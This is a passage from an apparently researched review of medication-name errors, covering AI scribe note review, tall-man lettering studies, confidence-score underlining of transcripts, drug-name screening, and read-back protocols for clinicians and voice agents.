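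The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged. They may have read those notes and found nothing to fix, since they gave 68 percent of the rated drafts a perfect score. Some physicians changed about 2 percent of the words on average, and others changed 69 percent. Much of that variation may reflect style or specialty, but some doctors probably read more closely than others.

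A more basic problem with the 5.3 percent is that it reflects only what the physicians noticed when they rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later. Measuring how much reviewers miss requires knowing in advance where the errors are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, cites a 2025 experiment, also led by Biro, in which researchers planted errors in notes. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. In another study it cites, clinicians found only 50.4 percent of the omissions, even with the source document next to the note.

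In the experiment with planted errors, physicians missed omissions and wrong statements at about the same rate, though Biro had expected omissions to be harder to spot because a reader has to remember what is missing. So a wrong drug name may not be much easier to catch than a missing one. If the physicians at Davis were no better at finding errors than those in the experiment, the true share of drafts with a serious error would be three or four times 5.3 percent. They may well have been better, since they had been in the room and serious errors could be easier to notice.

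Other figures are much more encouraging. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The difference may arise because raw speech recognition output often contains odd words that attract attention, whereas a scribe's language model writes smoothly. Careful review also takes time, and doctors use scribes largely to save time. The same review article cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

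A plausible draft can also change what an expert believes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

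Checking a note for a drug the doctor has just prescribed is easier than reading a mammogram, because the doctor already knows which drug it was. Doctors therefore seem more likely to catch a wrong drug in their own plan than in a list of medicines that the patient recited from memory, but none of these studies tested this.

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that a scribe is safe only if reviewers can find the errors and actually review the notes. They write that the published evidence "speaks to neither". That is slightly too strong, given the experiment with planted errors, but that experiment doesn't show what busy doctors do with real notes. Raka and colleagues are right that nobody has measured how many errors remain in the notes trainees sign, and there seems to be little evidence about experienced doctors either. Once a doctor signs a note, any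 error in it also carries the doctor's authority, much as the 80 units of insulin did on the Alabama form.

Patients in England have often found the mistakes themselves. According to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026), the national patient watchdog began its research because patients had reported errors in their records. Stanciuc describes a note that had a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In another case, a patient was wrongly informed that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Few patients would know to question the wording of a nerve test, though they could easily recognise a drug they had never taken.

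## Marking the risky words: tall-man lettering and highlighted transcripts

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note has to check every word equally carefully, because a wrongly transcribed drug name looks just like a correct one. One remedy is to mark the words that need a second look. Pharmacies have done this for more than twenty years by printing parts of confusable drug names in capitals. Transcription software can do something similar by underlining the words with the lowest confidence scores.

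### Capitals for confusable names

Tall-man lettering capitalizes the parts of similar drug names that differ, as in vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine. The capitals make the names look less alike and draw the reader's eye to the letters that differ. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began recommending this style for some names. The Joint Commission recommended it in 2007 as one of several ways to meet a national safety goal, but never required it. ISMP has published a list of additional names since 2008, and by 2023 the FDA and ISMP lists together covered about 170 names.

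ISMP (2023) decides which letters to capitalise by following the CD3 rule whenever possible. For hydroxyzine and hydralazine, one starts from the left, leaves the shared "hydr" in lower case and capitalises the rest, which gives hydrOXYZINE and hydrALAZINE. Then one works from the right and returns the shared "zine" to lower case, which gives hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. The FDA's list nevertheless has hydrALAZINE, so official spellings don't always follow the rule.

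Drugs whose names resemble several others are harder to distinguish with capitals. The capitals in CARBOplatin separate it from CISplatin, but they also emphasise the letters it shares with a third drug, carboprost.

Tall-man capitals can only help prevent reading errors. If a doctor orders hydroxyzine by telephone and the pharmacist hears "hydralazine", the pharmacist will look for hydralazine on the screen, and the capitals will make the wrong drug easier to find. The same happens if a speech recogniser writes the wrong name, because a program that adds the capitals will add them to whatever name it receives.

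Tall-man letters could help at a later step, when someone picks a name from a list on a screen. The procarbazine order may have gone wrong at that step, but neither procarbazine nor prochlorperazine is on the 2023 tall-man lists.

### Small gains in the laboratory

Most laboratory experiments have found that tall-man lettering makes people less likely to confuse similar names. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) summarises many of them. In one, Filik and colleagues (2006) tested 28 people without medical training on 60 pairs of similar names. The error rate was 8.9 percent in lower case and 7.8 percent with tall-man lettering. Participants also responded faster with the capitals, but only if the researchers had told them what the capitals were for.

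*Tallman lettering as a strategy for differentiation in look-alike, sound-alike drug names* (DeHenau et al., 2016) found a much larger effect. Health professionals and lay people watched two alternating screens, each with a grid of 16 drug labels, and pressed a key when they noticed a name changing. They noticed 85.9 percent of the changes when the names were in lower case and 95.1 percent when they were in tall-man lettering.

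The capitals helped most when a participant knew only one name of the pair. This is encouraging, because such a reader is presumably the most likely to misread the unfamiliar name as the familiar one, much as listeners in noise mistook rare drug names for common ones. It also means that a pharmacist who knows both drugs well may gain little.

Two other experiments, by Filik and colleagues (2010) and by Darker and colleagues in *The influence of 'Tall Man' lettering on errors of visual perception* (2011), tested health professionals. Or and Wang (2014) tested pharmacy students. In a later experiment, Wang and Or had nurses read an electronic prescription, memorise the name and then find the drug on a mock pharmacy shelf.

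| Experiment | Participants | Task | Errors, lower case | Errors, tall-man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filik 2006 | 28 lay people | Tell similar names apart | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Filik 2010 | 127 health professionals | Look for a name in a list that contains only its look-alike | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Darker 2011 | 133 health professionals | Identify a written name | 22% | 16–18% |
| Or and Wang 2014 | 40 pharmacy students | Judge whether two names are the same | 9.8% | 4.5% |
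| DeHenau 2016 | 80 professionals and lay people | Notice a changing name | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Wang and Or | 40 nurses | Find a prescribed drug on a shelf | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The shelf task is the closest to real pharmacy work, and it is the only one in the table without a benefit. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nurses made so few errors that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect, and Wang and Or suspected they had run too few trials.

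The experiments also raise doubts about why the capitals work. In the test by Darker and colleagues, names written entirely in capitals did as well as the best tall-man version, so some of the benefit may come from larger letters rather than from marking the differences. Pharmacy students made even fewer errors with bold or coloured letters than with capitals.

Capitals may also just make people more likely to answer "different". In a second experiment from 2010, Filik and colleagues asked 56 younger and older adults to compare names. When the names differed, tall-man lettering reduced errors from 17.2 to 11.1 percent. When the names were the same, errors rose from 19.6 to 22.3 percent. If half the pairs differed, the overall error rate would fall only from 18.4 to 16.7 percent. A pharmacy might still welcome the trade, since missing a difference can harm a patient, while a false alarm only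 means checking again.

In *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions* (LASA stands for "look-alike, sound-alike"), Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2020) applied stricter criteria and accepted only six studies, all done in laboratories. Four found a benefit from tall-man lettering, alone or combined with bold type. The reviewers rated the evidence as low quality and concluded that the lettering is marginally effective. They suggested a "quasi-placebo effect", meaning that readers benefit more if they know what the capitals are for. The faster responses of the informed participants in 2006 and the larger benefit that DeHenau and colleagues found for professionals both fit this idea. But another of the experiments found a larger benefit for lay people, who are less likely to know the purpose.

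If knowing the purpose matters, there are two possible reasons. The capitals may act as a warning that a name is risky, in which case hospitals should make sure everyone understands the warning. Or participants who knew what the researchers hoped to find may have tried harder, in which case the benefit could disappear on a long shift. Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter, in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* (2016), took the second possibility seriously. The purpose stays fresher in people's minds during a short experiment than during a day of repetitive work.

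### Nine years in children's hospitals

The largest test of tall-man lettering in practice found no effect. In *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* (2015), Zhong and colleagues examined more than 1.6 million stays at 42 US children's hospitals from 2004 to 2012. They chose 12 pairs of confusable drugs and searched pharmacy records for suspicious switches between the drugs in each pair within a few days. For example, if a child received one drug for a day and then the other for three days, the first order might have been a mistake that someone corrected.

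Such switches occurred in about 0.9 of every 1,000 stays, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy*. The study, led by Chris Feudtner, found that the rate did not fall after the Joint Commission's 2007 recommendation or at any other time.

At that rate, the records contained about 1,500 suspicious switches. That is probably enough to reveal a large effect, such as a halving of the rate, if most of the hospitals had adopted the capitals. But Lambert and colleagues pointed out that the study had no record of which hospitals used tall-man lettering, for which names, or from what date. If many hospitals never used it for these drugs, the study couldn't have found a benefit.

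They also had concerns about the drug pairs and how the study counted errors. The records listed only generic names, so the researchers had to convert brand names to generic ones, and some pairs no longer looked alike. Prozac resembles Prograf, for instance, but their generic names are fluoxetine and tacrolimus. Some patients may also have needed both drugs, and nobody reviewed their charts to check.

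The method also misses errors that nobody corrected, because a wrong drug given throughout a child's stay looks like an intended one. This could hide a benefit, because if the capitals prevented some errors and helped staff catch others that would have gone unnoticed, the number of corrected errors might hardly change.

The study is therefore good evidence that recommending tall-man lettering to hospitals does not bring a large, reliable benefit, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the lettering where staff see it every day.

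### Should hospitals wait for proof?

Lambert and colleagues were more critical of how the practice spread. By 2007, when it came into wide use, only two published experiments had measured its effect on errors. They involved 88 lay people in total and no health professionals, and only one found a reduction. By 2016, 8 of the 13 experiments that had measured errors had found a reduction. A robust benefit should have appeared in nearly all of them, and journals may have been less likely to publish experiments that found no benefit.

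ISMP replies that the evidence is mixed mainly because the studies used different methods and had serious limitations. It considers the existing findings and practitioners' experience enough to justify a simple measure, and argues that waiting for "irrefutable, scientific proof" undervalues both. In a statement about its latest additions, ISMP also says that hospitals can use the lettering at little or no cost.

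ISMP also cites its own survey of 298 health professionals, conducted in late 2022 according to Pharmacy Practice News' *ISMP Updates Recommendations for Tall Man Lettering for Drug Names*. Of the respondents, 87 percent could recall at least one occasion when tall-man lettering had kept them from making an error. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people can't know whether they would have noticed the name without the capitals, and they can't recall mix-ups they never noticed.

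Even a cheap measure takes staff time from other work. Lambert and colleagues note that hospitals have limited IT staff, who have to postpone one safety project to carry out another. This is a good argument against building a programme around tall-man lettering, but hardly a reason to remove capitals that a hospital already uses. ISMP itself recommends the lettering as one measure among many. The more serious risk is that a hospital assumes the capitals have solved the problem and neglects checks that work better.

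A better study would randomly assign hospitals or pharmacies to use the lettering or not, and count errors by direct observation or chart review. In 2023 ISMP described a four-year project at Northwestern University, which Lambert leads, the FDA funds, and ISMP is helping with. The project compares several ways of marking drug names and tests whether tall-man lettering reduces errors when people select a drug. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

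### Underlining the words a recogniser doubted

Tall-man lettering marks every appearance of a name that people already know to be risky. Speech recognition software could in principle do much better, because many recognisers give each word a confidence score. The software can underline every word that scores below a threshold, so it would mark a drug name that the speaker mumbled but not one that came through clearly.

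Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well this works. They ran 90 English recordings, each three minutes long, through nine recognisers, including those of Amazon and Google as well as Whisper. They then compared the words with low scores to the words that were actually wrong, using two measures:

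- **Precision** is the share of marked words that are really wrong. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.55.
- **Recall** is the share of wrong words that the software marks. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.64.

So about half the marks were false alarms, and about half the errors were unmarked. For example, if 30 words were wrong in a 466-word transcript, the average length in the test, software with precision and recall of 0.5 would underline 30 words, 15 of them wrong, and miss the other 15 errors.

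A marked word has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 6 percent for a word picked at random. But 15 of the 436 unmarked words, or 3.4 percent, are also wrong, so an unmarked word is still about half as likely to be wrong as a random one, and a doctor who checks only the marked words would miss half the errors.

The scores ranked words fairly well. Depending on the recogniser, a randomly chosen wrong word had a 68 to 87 percent chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen correct one. But correct words are so common that even if only a small fraction of them get low scores, they make up a large share of the marked words. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

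Real products would probably do worse than this, because Kuhn and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each transcript, which a developer could not know in advance. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, and for some recognisers it varied a lot between recordings.

The figures also leave out 7,489 words that the recognisers dropped, because a missing word has no score. This is a serious gap for clinical notes, where a dropped "no" or "don't" can reverse a finding.

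### What the marks did for readers

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 native German speakers to correct three transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person worked once without marks, once with about 4 percent of the words underlined, and once with 13 to 21 percent underlined. Their corrections reduced the word error rate by 47 percent without marks, 48 percent with moderate marking, and 45 percent with frequent marking. These differences could easily be due to chance.

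With moderate marking, the odds that someone changed a marked error were 2.6 times the odds for an unmarked one. Since the total did not improve, the marks may have drawn attention to some errors at the expense of others. With frequent marking, the researchers found no clear difference between marked and unmarked errors.

Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, 10 found them irritating and 7 said they started ignoring them after a while. Participants also rated the frequent marks as less accurate and less helpful than the moderate ones.

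With only 36 participants, the study can't rule out a small benefit, and its conditions made the marks harder to use. People corrected the text while the audio played, with no way to replay it, so they couldn't check a suspicious word. A doctor who sees an underlined drug name, by contrast, may still remember which drug they prescribed. But Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be ineffective even when people have more time, because the scores are unreliable. They cite one earlier study, on voicemail transcripts, in which marks made corrections slightly more accurate but no faster.

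Tall-man lettering and underlining both rely on the reader's attention, which falls as marks become more common or less accurate. A tall-man name looks the same in a correct order as in a wrong one, so a pharmacist sees the capitals thousands of times without finding an error. *TALLman Lettering*, a 2015 article by Patient Safety Solutions, raises the concern that overuse could lead to fatigue, as it does with hospital alarms. ISMP's Canadian sister organisation limited its list to 33 pairs partly for this reason.

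This worry is plausible for capitals, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. For transcripts, Kuhn and colleagues' experiment provides some direct evidence, since the link between marks and corrections weakened when the software marked more words. Some hospitals' disclaimers on dictated records are an extreme case, because they in effect mark every word.

A designer could try underlining only doubtful drug names, doses and negations. A doctor would then see only a few marks per note, all on words where an error could hurt someone. Kuhn and colleagues didn't test this, and it would miss a wrong drug name with a high confidence score.

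Showing doubt to busy clinicians can also add to their mental load. Tsai et al. (2025), who studied displays of an AI's uncertainty for pharmacists verifying medication, recommend designing the displays around the users' workflow to avoid this. Underlining has no effect in a pipeline where nobody reads the transcript, but the software can pass the scores to the next model instead.

### Choosing names that people won't confuse

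Regulators can avoid some of these problems by rejecting a confusable name before the drug reaches the market. A safe name protects patients even if the pharmacist is tired, and it can prevent mishearing as well as misreading. According to a Northwestern University page about Lambert's work, the FDA requires companies to submit safety studies of proposed names, which can include computer searches for similar names and experiments in which people try to see, hear or remember the new name.

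A computer search needs a measure of similarity. One option is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that one must change, add or remove to turn one name into the other. Another is to count shared pairs of neighbouring letters:

similarity = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the first name + pairs in the second name)

| Names | Edit distance | Shared pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyzine and hydralazine | 3 | 6 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
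| Procarbazine and prochlorperazine | 6 | 7 | 14/26 ≈ 0.54 |

Procarbazine and prochlorperazine are twice as far apart as the first pair by edit distance, but almost as similar when compared by letter pairs, because they share a beginning and an ending. A search that used only edit distance might have missed them. Screeners therefore combine several measures and also compare pronunciation, strength, dosage form and route. Strength matters because a wrong name is harder to notice if the dose would be normal for both drugs.

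Tests on people can catch confusions that such formulas miss, but for years nobody had shown that these tests predict real errors. The 2025 study by Lambert and colleagues, partly meant to fill this gap, linked laboratory scores to errors in pharmacies. Earlier work had tested pairs of names, but regulators have to compare a proposed name with every name already on the market. Hydroxyzine, for example, can be confused with hydralazine, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide.

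The link they found is strong enough to help choose among candidate names, but too weak to certify one as safe. Lambert is an expert on this subject but also has a commercial interest in it. In 2016 he declared that he part-owned two companies that sell software and advice on preventing name confusion.

Some of the similarity between generic drug names is deliberate. In the US, a separate council chooses the names, and the FDA explains that they are built on established stems, or groups of letters. Related drugs therefore often share part of their names, which helps clinicians recognise the type of drug but makes the drugs easier to mix up. Five antibiotics beginning with "cef" appear on ISMP's list as confusable with one another.

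Screening also doesn't fix names already in use, and it doesn't stop every confusing new one. Migalastat entered the US market in 2018, and the FDA now recommends tall-man lettering to distinguish it from the older miglustat.

Companies could add speech recognisers to these tests by playing recordings of a proposed name, in various accents and noise levels, and checking the transcripts. Similarity formulas would not have predicted that a recogniser would turn esomeprazole into Xarelto. But the test results would go out of date as recognisers change, whereas a drug usually keeps its name for decades.

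## Read-back: asking the source to confirm

Capitals and underlining can make a reader look harder at a drug name, but looking harder won't reveal that the caller said a different one. The caller can reveal it, if someone asks. Read-back makes asking a routine, in four steps:

1. A doctor gives an order aloud, say for hydroxyzine 25 mg.
2. The nurse or pharmacist who receives the order writes it down.
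3. The receiver reads the order aloud from the written version.
4. The doctor confirms or corrects it.

The receiver has to write the message down before reading it back. Suppose a nurse hears "25" correctly but writes 250. If the nurse repeats the order from memory, the doctor hears "25" and agrees, and the 250 stays on the form. Reading from the form checks what the nurse wrote as well as what the nurse heard. In its *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, accepts repetition from memory only in situations such as emergencies and sterile procedures.

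Having the receiver recheck a message can't replace asking the sender to confirm it. *Voice Mail* (Gaunt, 2009) describes a nurse who left a pharmacy a message ordering "6 mercaptopurine 50 mg daily for 30 days" for a patient with ulcerative colitis. The 6 was part of an informal name for the drug, but the pharmacy technician took it for the number of tablets. For five days, the patient took six tablets a day instead of one, and became very ill. When the pharmacist later asked a few colleagues about the message, they all understood it as the technician had.

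The colleagues had only the same message to go on, so their agreement added almost nothing, whereas asking the nurse would have provided new information. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) likewise says that only the prescriber can verify that the receiver heard correctly.

Repeating the message word for word might not have helped either, because the nurse would have recognised the wording and agreed. Reading back "take six tablets once a day" would probably have prompted a correction. It is therefore safer to read back what one is about to do than what one heard.

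### Errors that read-back caught in hospitals

Pilots have long had to repeat instructions from air traffic controllers. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar practice at three health care organisations, where laboratory staff phoned someone with a critical test result and asked that person to repeat it. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5 percent), and the callers corrected them.

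Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. That adds up to about three hours for all the calls, or six minutes for each error corrected. The study had no comparison group, but the callers heard each error, so it still shows that read-back catches errors. It doesn't show how many errors they missed, or how many of the 29 would have harmed a patient.

Cincinnati Children's Hospital tested read-back on ward rounds, where a senior doctor gave orders aloud at the bedside and a resident typed them into a computer. For five days, an attending physician audited all the orders after rounds without telling the residents. MDedge's *Readback System Eliminates Errors At Ohio Hospital* reports errors in 7 of 77 orders (9.1 percent). Most were wrong doses that would not have affected the patient's safety, but in two cases the resident had entered the wrong drug.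 The residents then began reading the orders back before leaving each room. Over another five days, the audit found no errors in 75 orders.

Accounts of the study differ on the size of the first group. The Cincinnati Children's press release, *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, mentions 70 orders, but no whole number of errors in 70 orders comes to 9.1 percent, while 7 errors in 77 orders does. *To prevent ordering errors, one hospital is bringing “read backs”* (Today's Hospitalist, 2006) refers to orders for 70 patients, which may be where the number came from.

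The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven errors had fallen at random among the 152 orders, the probability of all seven landing in the first group would have been less than 1 percent. But with zero errors in 75 orders, the true error rate with read-back could still be as high as about 4 percent, and two wrong-drug errors are too few to show that read-back prevents that kind of error in particular. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the new procedure. Michael Vossmeyer, who led the project, told Today's Hospitalist that he had wanted something "quick-and-dirty".

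Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk, in *Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors*, followed 124 rounds in two Canadian intensive care units in 2016. During 52 of them, a nurse read the written orders back to the whole team. At least one order needed correcting after 21 percent of these rounds, compared with 76 percent of the other 72.

Read-back took 34 seconds per patient, or about four minutes for a typical round of seven patients. The pharmacist then spent an average of 1.1 minutes sorting out errors after each round, compared with 8.6 without read-back. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they must be averages, because most rounds with read-back had no errors to sort out.) Read-back may not have saved staff time overall, because it took four minutes from a whole team to save one pharmacist 7.5 minutes. However, the study left out the time that nurses and other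 staff lost to wrong orders, so it may understate the time saved.

The senior doctor on each round decided whether to use read-back, so the more careful doctors may have chosen it more often. One pharmacist collected all the data and knew which rounds had used read-back. The difference between 21 and 76 percent is so large that read-back probably accounts for some of it, but a randomised trial could well find a smaller effect.

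The main study to compare spoken and written medication orders found a lower error rate in the spoken ones. West, Levine and colleagues (1994), in *Pediatric Medication Order Error Rates Related to the Mode of Order Transmission*, recorded all medication and fluid orders at a children's hospital for three months. They found 2.6 errors per 1,000 verbal orders, compared with 8.5 for handwritten orders and 6.3 for orders that doctors entered by computer.

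Patient Safety Solutions' *Verbal Orders* (2012) suggests why this could be true. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, the receiver can ask a question immediately, and doctors tend to give simpler orders by voice. West and colleagues found no difference for drugs that doctors rarely ordered aloud, which they presumed to be the more complex ones.

But their method would miss many mishearings, because it counted errors that pharmacists spotted when reviewing orders or that nurses reported. If a nurse hears the wrong drug and writes a plausible order for it, the pharmacist has no reason to object. At Cincinnati, where a senior doctor audited every order, the error rate without read-back was about 35 times West and colleagues' rate for verbal orders, though the two studies probably defined errors differently. The 1994 result is a good reason to doubt that a general ban on spoken orders would make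 hospitals safer, but it doesn't weaken the case for read-back, which can catch mishearings however common other errors are.

### Why read-back fails

People often skip the read-back. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) cites a 2017 ISMP survey of health professionals in which 45 percent of those who received spoken orders read them back less than half the time, and nine percent never did. Vossmeyer told Today's Hospitalist that even in the best circumstances, people remember a step like this only 85 to 90 percent of the time.

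If staff are equally likely to read back right and wrong orders, the share of errors that get through is:

errors remaining = 1 − (share of orders read back × share of errors the sender notices)

Suppose senders notice 90 percent of the errors they hear read back. If staff read back 85 percent of orders, about 24 percent of the errors remain, compared with 55 percent if they read back half.

A read-back can also be too incomplete to help. Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, observed doctors treating badly injured patients at a US trauma centre. Someone repeated the order aloud for 73.5 percent of the medication orders, but only 14.1 percent of the orders included the drug, dose and route, and about a quarter didn't name the drug at all. If a doctor says "Give another 50 mcg" and a nurse repeats it, the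 nurse has confirmed the dose but not the drug. An observer standing within five feet of the doctor leading the team couldn't hear 22 percent of the medication orders.

Then there is the sender, who may be attending to another patient while the nurse reads. Even a doctor who listens may hear what they expect to hear. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor who ordered hydroxyzine is 99 percent sure that the nurse wrote it down correctly. The nurse reads back "hydralazine" on a bad line, and the sound favours hydralazine by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule gives:

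odds that the nurse wrote hydroxyzine = 99 × 1/20 ≈ 5

The doctor should still be about 83 percent sure that the order is right, and will probably say yes. If the nurse spells the name and the letters favour hydralazine by 1,000 to 1, the odds that the order is right fall to about 0.1, and the doctor is likely to object.

Saying a confusable name again, on the same line and in the same accent, often leads to the same mistake. NCC MERP and the Pennsylvania article recommend ways of adding different evidence:

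- **Spell the name**, with a word for each letter that could be unclear, such as "D as in David". Giving both the brand and the generic name also helps, since Vistaril, a brand of hydroxyzine, sounds nothing like hydralazine.
- **Say each digit of a number separately**, as in "fifteen milligrams, one five". In one Pennsylvania case, a patient mentioned taking five 30 mg tablets of phenobarbital, and the doctor wrote 530 mg. "Five three zero" would have been hard to mistake for the right dose, which was 150 mg.
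- **State the indication**, the condition the drug is for. Most sound-alike pairs that people report have different indications, so "for itching" would reveal a mix-up between hydroxyzine and hydralazine, a blood pressure drug.

The Pennsylvania article backs its advice on spelling and digits with case reports rather than trials, so it's unclear how much each measure adds.

NCC MERP doesn't consider read-back enough for some drugs. It opposes all verbal orders for cancer drugs because they are rarely urgent and a small error can be dangerous. A voice ordering system with the same rule would have blocked the procarbazine order, even though the prescriber never meant to order chemotherapy.

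Read-back can't catch an error if the sender intends the wrong thing. In another Pennsylvania case, a doctor ordered the antibiotic Zosyn for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Neither the doctor nor the nurse realised that Zosyn is unsafe for such patients, so even a perfect read-back would have confirmed the order.

### What a voice agent should read back

A voice agent can follow the same steps. The language model prepares a tool call, the agent reads its contents aloud, and the software runs the command only if the user agrees. How much the agreement is worth depends on the question:

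| The agent asks | What a "yes" confirms |
|---|---|
| "Shall I place your order?" | The user wants to order something |
| "Something for the patient's nausea, correct?" | The reason for the order |
| "Procarbazine, fifty milligrams, five zero, by mouth, once a day?" | The drug, dose, route and schedule |

The prescriber in the procarbazine case could have answered yes to either of the first two questions without learning which drug was in the order. The third question would have given him a chance to notice the error, whatever its cause. He might still have missed it, since he had already overlooked the name on the screen, but a spelled-out name would have improved his chances.

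Negations need the same care as names and numbers. Suppose a patient says "Don't refill the metoprolol" and the recogniser drops the "don't". The patient will answer yes to "You're calling about your metoprolol refill?" whether or not they want the refill, but should answer no to "I will refill your metoprolol". In the tests by Wang and colleagues, errors in negations, numbers and names spoiled actions most often, so an agent that can't read everything back should start with those.

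The wording of the confirmation question should also come directly from the fields of the tool call. If the language model composes the question separately, it may use the right drug name in the question and a wrong one in the command. For the same reason, the system must send the command unchanged after the user confirms it.

### What checking gains voice agents

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) measured how often voice agents check what they hear and how much checking helps. They tested systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 short calls. In most calls, the agent had to collect a single value, such as a name, date or medication, and store it exactly. A text agent got all 200 right, so the difficulty was in the speech.

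In one version, the instructions suggested verifying letter by letter when unsure, but the agent decided when and how to check. In the other, they prescribed a fixed routine of spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming. Ray and Barres counted a task as reliably solved only if the agent succeeded in a normal call, a noisy call and a call with interruptions. The agents reliably solved 14 to 41 percent of the tasks when they decided how to check and 37 to 54 percent with the fixed routine, which added 21 to 28 seconds per call.

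When the agents chose for themselves, checking corrected only a small share of their errors:

| System | First attempts wrong | Wrong attempts the agent checked | Checked errors repaired | All errors repaired after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 69% | 66% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| Grok Voice | 42% | 94% | 24% | 23% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Grok checked nearly everything, right or wrong, and still repaired less than a quarter of its errors, so asking more often would not have been enough. After a check, agents often insisted on the wrong value or invented a new one. They corrected 26 percent of wrong values after only reading them back, 24 percent after only asking for the spelling, and 35 percent after doing both, compared with 10 percent after doing neither. The agents chose which values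 to check, so these figures don't show exactly how much each step contributes.

Medications had the worst results of the ten types of value. Without the fixed routine, the agents reliably got a drug name right in about 1 of 60 cases, compared with 60 percent for dates. They had no list of drug names to check what they heard against. Failure was also more likely when a call required more values. Even with the routine, the agents got every value right in only 53 percent of calls that required three, and a drug order usually has at least four.

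The results would probably be worse with real callers. The simulated caller spelled accurately and corrected wrong read-backs. It also couldn't mishear the agent, because the test didn't use speech recognition on the caller's side. Between 2 and 4 percent of the agents' spoken sentences had a clear defect, such as a mispronounced or missing word, so a person might hear a wrong value even when the agent had stored the right one.

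*τ-Voice* instructed its agents to ask for names and IDs letter by letter, and the agents still got many of them wrong. Spelling gives the recogniser more information, but the recogniser can also mishear individual letters.

An agent could also base its question on what went wrong. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, trained small programs to detect likely errors from a recogniser's internal data and to separate noisy words from unfamiliar ones. If noise was the problem, a language model asked the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the word was unfamiliar, it asked for an explanation or the spelling, because repeating a clearly spoken name doesn't help if the recogniser has never learned it.

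After up to three rounds of questions, the word error rate fell from 17.6 to 12.1 percent on noisy financial speech and from 6.1 to 4.7 percent on English with an Indian accent. In a separate test, asking questions recovered about 78 percent of the answer quality lost to distorted audio. On clear speech read aloud, a language model that picked from the recogniser's alternatives did about as well without asking anything.

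These users were also simulated, and they replied in a clean synthetic voice. When Peng and colleagues gave the replies the original speaker's accent, about a third of the improvement on accented speech disappeared. The programs also missed 42 percent of the wrong words in clear financial speech and 61 percent in accented speech, so the agent could not ask about those errors. For a drug name or dose, it is therefore safer to read the value back every time than to do so only when a program flags a possible error.

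### Time, annoyance and false reassurance

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the harm it could prevent. Twenty-five extra seconds are worth spending to get a prescription right, but would be maddening for every request to turn on a light. In the *EVA-Bench* instructions, Bogavelli and colleagues expect an agent to clear up ambiguity before it changes a record or does something irreversible, but not before a simple lookup.

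Users sometimes prefer to be asked more often. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised an AI agent on multi-step tasks. Thirty-nine of them preferred confirming at intermediate steps, and seven preferred a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate checks also reduced the average completion time, because people caught early mistakes before the agent had built on them. When the mistake came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. For a drug order, this suggests confirming the name before the agent works out the dose and schedule. The study didn't involve misheard speech, though, and a caller who has to spell out a long drug name may be less patient.

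Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a text assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

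They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, follow their answer, and still miss the one-week deadline for installation. A voice agent could create the same false confidence by asking a doctor whether a patient prefers tablets or liquid and then ordering tablets of the wrong drug.

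## Checking an order against evidence from outside the transcript

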